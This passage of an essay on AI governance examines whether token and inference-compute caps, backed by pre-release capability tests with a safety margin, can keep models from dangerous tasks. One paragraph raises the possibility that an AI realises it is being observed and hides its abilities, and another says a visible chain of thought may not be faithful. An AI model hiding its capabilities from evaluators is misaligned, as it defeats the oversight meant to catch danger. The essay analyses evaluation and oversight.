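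Ruiloba Portilla found some support for keeping training thresholds. In public test results, models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and for models released in each half-year, extra tokens brought little or no improvement beyond some point. Ruiloba Portilla thinks this weakens Ord's example. The exchange rate between training and inference doesn't weaken it, because at Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training, 10,000 times more inference is worth $4/1.4 \approx 2.9$ orders of training, almost the same as Ord's 2.8. They disagree about whether a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations could make good use of 10,000 times more tokens. The data suggest that such models would level off first, but the number of tokens at which models do best has generally been growing.

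*The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, points out that safety tests with a fixed inference budget have the same weakness as legal thresholds. The paper recommends evaluations that account for the inference budget and, for regulated uses, logs of the model's reasoning. But it notes that a visible chain of thought may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

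Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, extend the criticism beyond inference. They describe three ways to get more from a model without changing the underlying model much:

- Inference gain comes from using more computation per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
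- Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a debugger and a code browser, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gain comes from things that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

One objection is that how much these methods help still depends on the underlying model, and most of the impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important, but reply that as these methods improve and spread, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level anyone can reach stays the same. They therefore want oversight of agents, cloud providers and the companies that build on models, as well as tests of the models themselves.

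A few proposals would limit inference directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Two would ban computing above a set speed, $10^{19}$ operations per second in one and $10^{20}$ in the other. Aguirre (2025) proposes the higher limit in *Keep the Future Human*, as part of a call for hard caps on both training and operation to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast.

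For the model with 100 billion active parameters, $10^{20}$ operations per second is enough for 500 million tokens per second, spread over many copies. The limit could stop a very large number of copies from working at once, but it's far too high to restrict a single agent. A speed limit also doesn't cap total computation, because a slower system can run for longer.

### The ceiling argument

Suppose a provider limits users to $B$ tokens and wants to show that the model can't do some dangerous task $X$. The argument needs five premises:

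1. The model's weights stay the same after the tests.
2. The limit covers everything a user spends on $X$, and not only each call.
3. The testers let the model use at least $B$ tokens.
4. The testers' elicitation was as good as any user's will be.
5. Users can't carry results from one session or account to another.

If all of these premises hold and the model succeeds at $X$ in tests less often than some acceptable rate, users won't exceed that rate either. The argument doesn't need a theorem about long chains of thought, which is an advantage because nobody has proved a useful lower bound for the tasks that worry people most.

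**Fixed weights.** The provider of a closed model controls its weights and can repeat the tests whenever it changes them. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its weights can't be assumed to stay fixed. This assumption may also become harder to satisfy for closed models. Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing during use and the model could drift away from the version that passed the tests, though they note that current language models are largely static.

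A user can also combine the capped model with uncapped ones. The provider can reasonably say it is responsible only for what its own model adds, but the tests then have to measure what the model adds to a system that may already be quite capable.

Providers have no reliable way to tell which of an account's requests belong to the same task, but they could cap the account's total monthly use. However, a customer who does 100 small jobs a month at 50,000 tokens each needs 5 million tokens, and another customer could use that many on one job. To be safe, the cap would have to be low enough that someone could use all of it on $X$ and still fail. Such a cap might be too low for many ordinary customers.

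Limits built into hardware have a similar weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes AI chips that stop after a set number of operations and warns that developers could divide a large training run into smaller runs that each stay under the cap. Inference is even easier to divide, because separate attempts at a task don't need to communicate.

The limit must also cover computation that produces no tokens, such as extra loops or latent steps. This is easier for providers, who know how their own models work and can count operations instead of tokens.

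**A large enough test.** Testers can easily give the model $B$ tokens, but they also need enough runs to detect rare successes. If a model fails in all of $n$ independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 failures, the rate could still be almost 1%, so a million attempts by users could produce nearly 10,000 successes. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs. At roughly \$100 for a run of 100 million tokens, that would cost \$30 million for a single task.

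Testers can learn more from each run by measuring partial progress. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, a model that never gets beyond step 10 is probably much further from success than one that often reaches step 31, though both have failed every time. This makes a much smaller test useful, but the estimate depends on how hard testers judge the remaining steps to be.

Goemans and colleagues point out that developers may not find the best scaffold before release. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference the setup can make. Once people know how to build a good scaffold, it spreads freely. Testers also can't try classified data they don't have.

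Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently intelligent AI could realise it was under observation and hide its abilities. They suggest recording how much computing power the AI uses for each process, in logs that it can't erase. That could reveal some hidden work, but a model that doesn't try would leave little to record.

Goemans and colleagues describe a more modest standard. Developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, because the absolute ceiling is hard to find. A developer might conclude, for example, that a small group with \$10,000 and three months couldn't do $X$. This helps the developer decide whether to release the model, but the conclusion doesn't apply to a better-funded group and can become outdated when someone publishes a better method. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing models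 again after release as new techniques appear.

The premise that nothing carries over between sessions is false for almost every useful service, because users can save text and files and continue in another session. Coding agents can work about as well from saved notes as from their full history, so a task that needs 10 million tokens may fit into ten sessions of 1 million.

A limit on tokens per hour could matter for tasks that are harder to interrupt, even if results carry over. Someone attacking a defended network, for example, may have to finish before the defenders react. Providers could also check customers' identities, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts but doesn't stop a group of people from working together. Goemans and colleagues discuss monitoring cloud services for unusual amounts of inference. They doubt that dangerous uses will stand out, since legitimate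 customers also run very large jobs, and they expect legal and privacy problems.

The most reliable solution is to restrict the model's output. Bostrom considered an extreme version of confinement in which an AI may answer only yes or no. Each answer then carries at most one bit, so users need 10,000 answers to get as much information as a paragraph of about 200 words can hold. This limits what users can carry from one session to the next, but few customers would pay for such a service.

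### Testing at 100 times the limit

A provider can make up for some of these weaknesses by testing the model with far more tokens than users will get. Suppose the limit is 1 million tokens per task and the testers allow 100 million. A larger limit never worsens the best result a model can get, so if the best method with up to 100 million tokens is safe, the best method with 1 million must be safe too.

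This conclusion holds however quickly ability grows with the budget. It holds even if the model only starts to succeed somewhere between the two budgets, as models did on AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, because testing at the larger budget would reveal that success. But testers have to try smaller budgets too, because models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer.

To see how much protection the margin gives, suppose the success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, in per cent, is

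$$S(B) = 10 + 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{B}{10^6}\right).$$

Suppose a provider limits users to 1 million tokens, and in testing the model succeeds 10% of the time with 1 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 30% with 100 million. That gain of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens is about the same as on FrontierMath and TerminalBench in AISI's study. If the provider accepts a success rate of up to 30%, the model passes. Users would exceed that rate only if they achieved more with 1 million tokens than the testers did with 100 million.

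The table uses three examples of changes that could do part of this: a search method that needs a quarter of the computation, as Snell and colleagues found; ten accounts that pool their tokens on one task; and a new model trained with ten times the computation, which needs about a fourteenth of the tokens in Ruiloba Portilla's example.

| Change | What 1 million tokens are now worth | Success rate |
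|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 10% |
| Better search method | 4 million | 16% |
| Ten pooled accounts | 10 million | 20% |
| New model | 14 million | 22% |
| Better method and pooled accounts | 40 million | 26% |
| New model and pooled accounts | 144 million | 32% |
| All three | 576 million | 38% |

The margin covers any one of these changes, but not a new model together with ten pooled accounts. Multiplying the factors assumes that the gains are independent, but they may overlap, because a method that helped an old model might add little to a new one that already works efficiently.

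Larger changes are plausible too. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, are worth about five times more training computation, and some are worth more than 20 times. By Ord's rule, five times more training computation corresponds to 10 times more tokens, and 20 times corresponds to 72 times more. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data helped as much as 1,000 times more pre-training would have. Taken literally, the rule converts that to about 19,000 times more tokens, far beyond the margin.

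A better scaffold may also raise the score directly without saving tokens. On the curve above, a gain of 20 points uses up the whole margin. Better memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 80 points at low effort, which on this curve would equal a budget 100 million times larger. That was a different kind of task, and few scaffolds help so much, but it shows that a margin set in tokens can be far too small if the model was tested without a useful tool.

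The margin protects even less when the curve is nearly flat. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds only 1 point, as on SWE-Bench Pro, a model that scores 30% with 100 million tokens still scores 28% with 1 million. The limit then adds little safety, and a scaffold that adds 3 points is enough to push the model's score above the acceptable rate.

### Keeping the margin

If the provider tests each new model before release, it can restore the margin by lowering the limit. In the example, the new model would score about 42% with 100 million tokens and reach 30% with 6.9 million. To keep a hundredfold margin, the provider would have to cut the limit from 1 million tokens to 69,000. Customers would pay for a better model but get much less use out of it. Under Ord's rule, ten times more training is equivalent to 27 times more tokens, so the limit would be even lower, at about 37,000 tokens.

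The test can also give early warning about future models. By the same rule, 100 times more inference has about the same effect as 25 times more training. A model's results with 100 million tokens therefore give a rough estimate of what a successor trained with 25 times the computation could do with 1 million. This estimate may make the successor look safer than it is if the current model levels off before 100 million tokens and the successor doesn't.

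Testing with such a margin is affordable only when the limit is low. At about \$100 per run, 300 runs of 100 million tokens cost \$30,000. If users could spend 100 million tokens, the testers would need 10 billion per run, and 300 runs would cost about \$3 million. Time might be a bigger obstacle, because an agent that takes ten hours to use 100 million tokens would need about six weeks to use 10 billion.

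But a low limit excludes much of the work people want agents to do. By AISI's rule of thumb, a task that takes a person an hour uses millions of tokens, so a limit of 1 million would stop agents from finishing many such tasks. This is Bostrom's dilemma again, though a provider can now measure both how much useful work a limit prevents and how well the model does on dangerous tasks within it. A limit might still make sense for a product that only needs short answers, such as a customer-service assistant.

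Providers could instead limit what users spend, but a margin in dollars shrinks as models get cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold per year. If the cost of dangerous tasks falls at the same rate and users can switch to each new model, a hundredfold margin lasts about 13 months. Leaving out an outlier and using a weighted average lowers the estimate to 27-fold per year, and the margin then lasts about 17 months.
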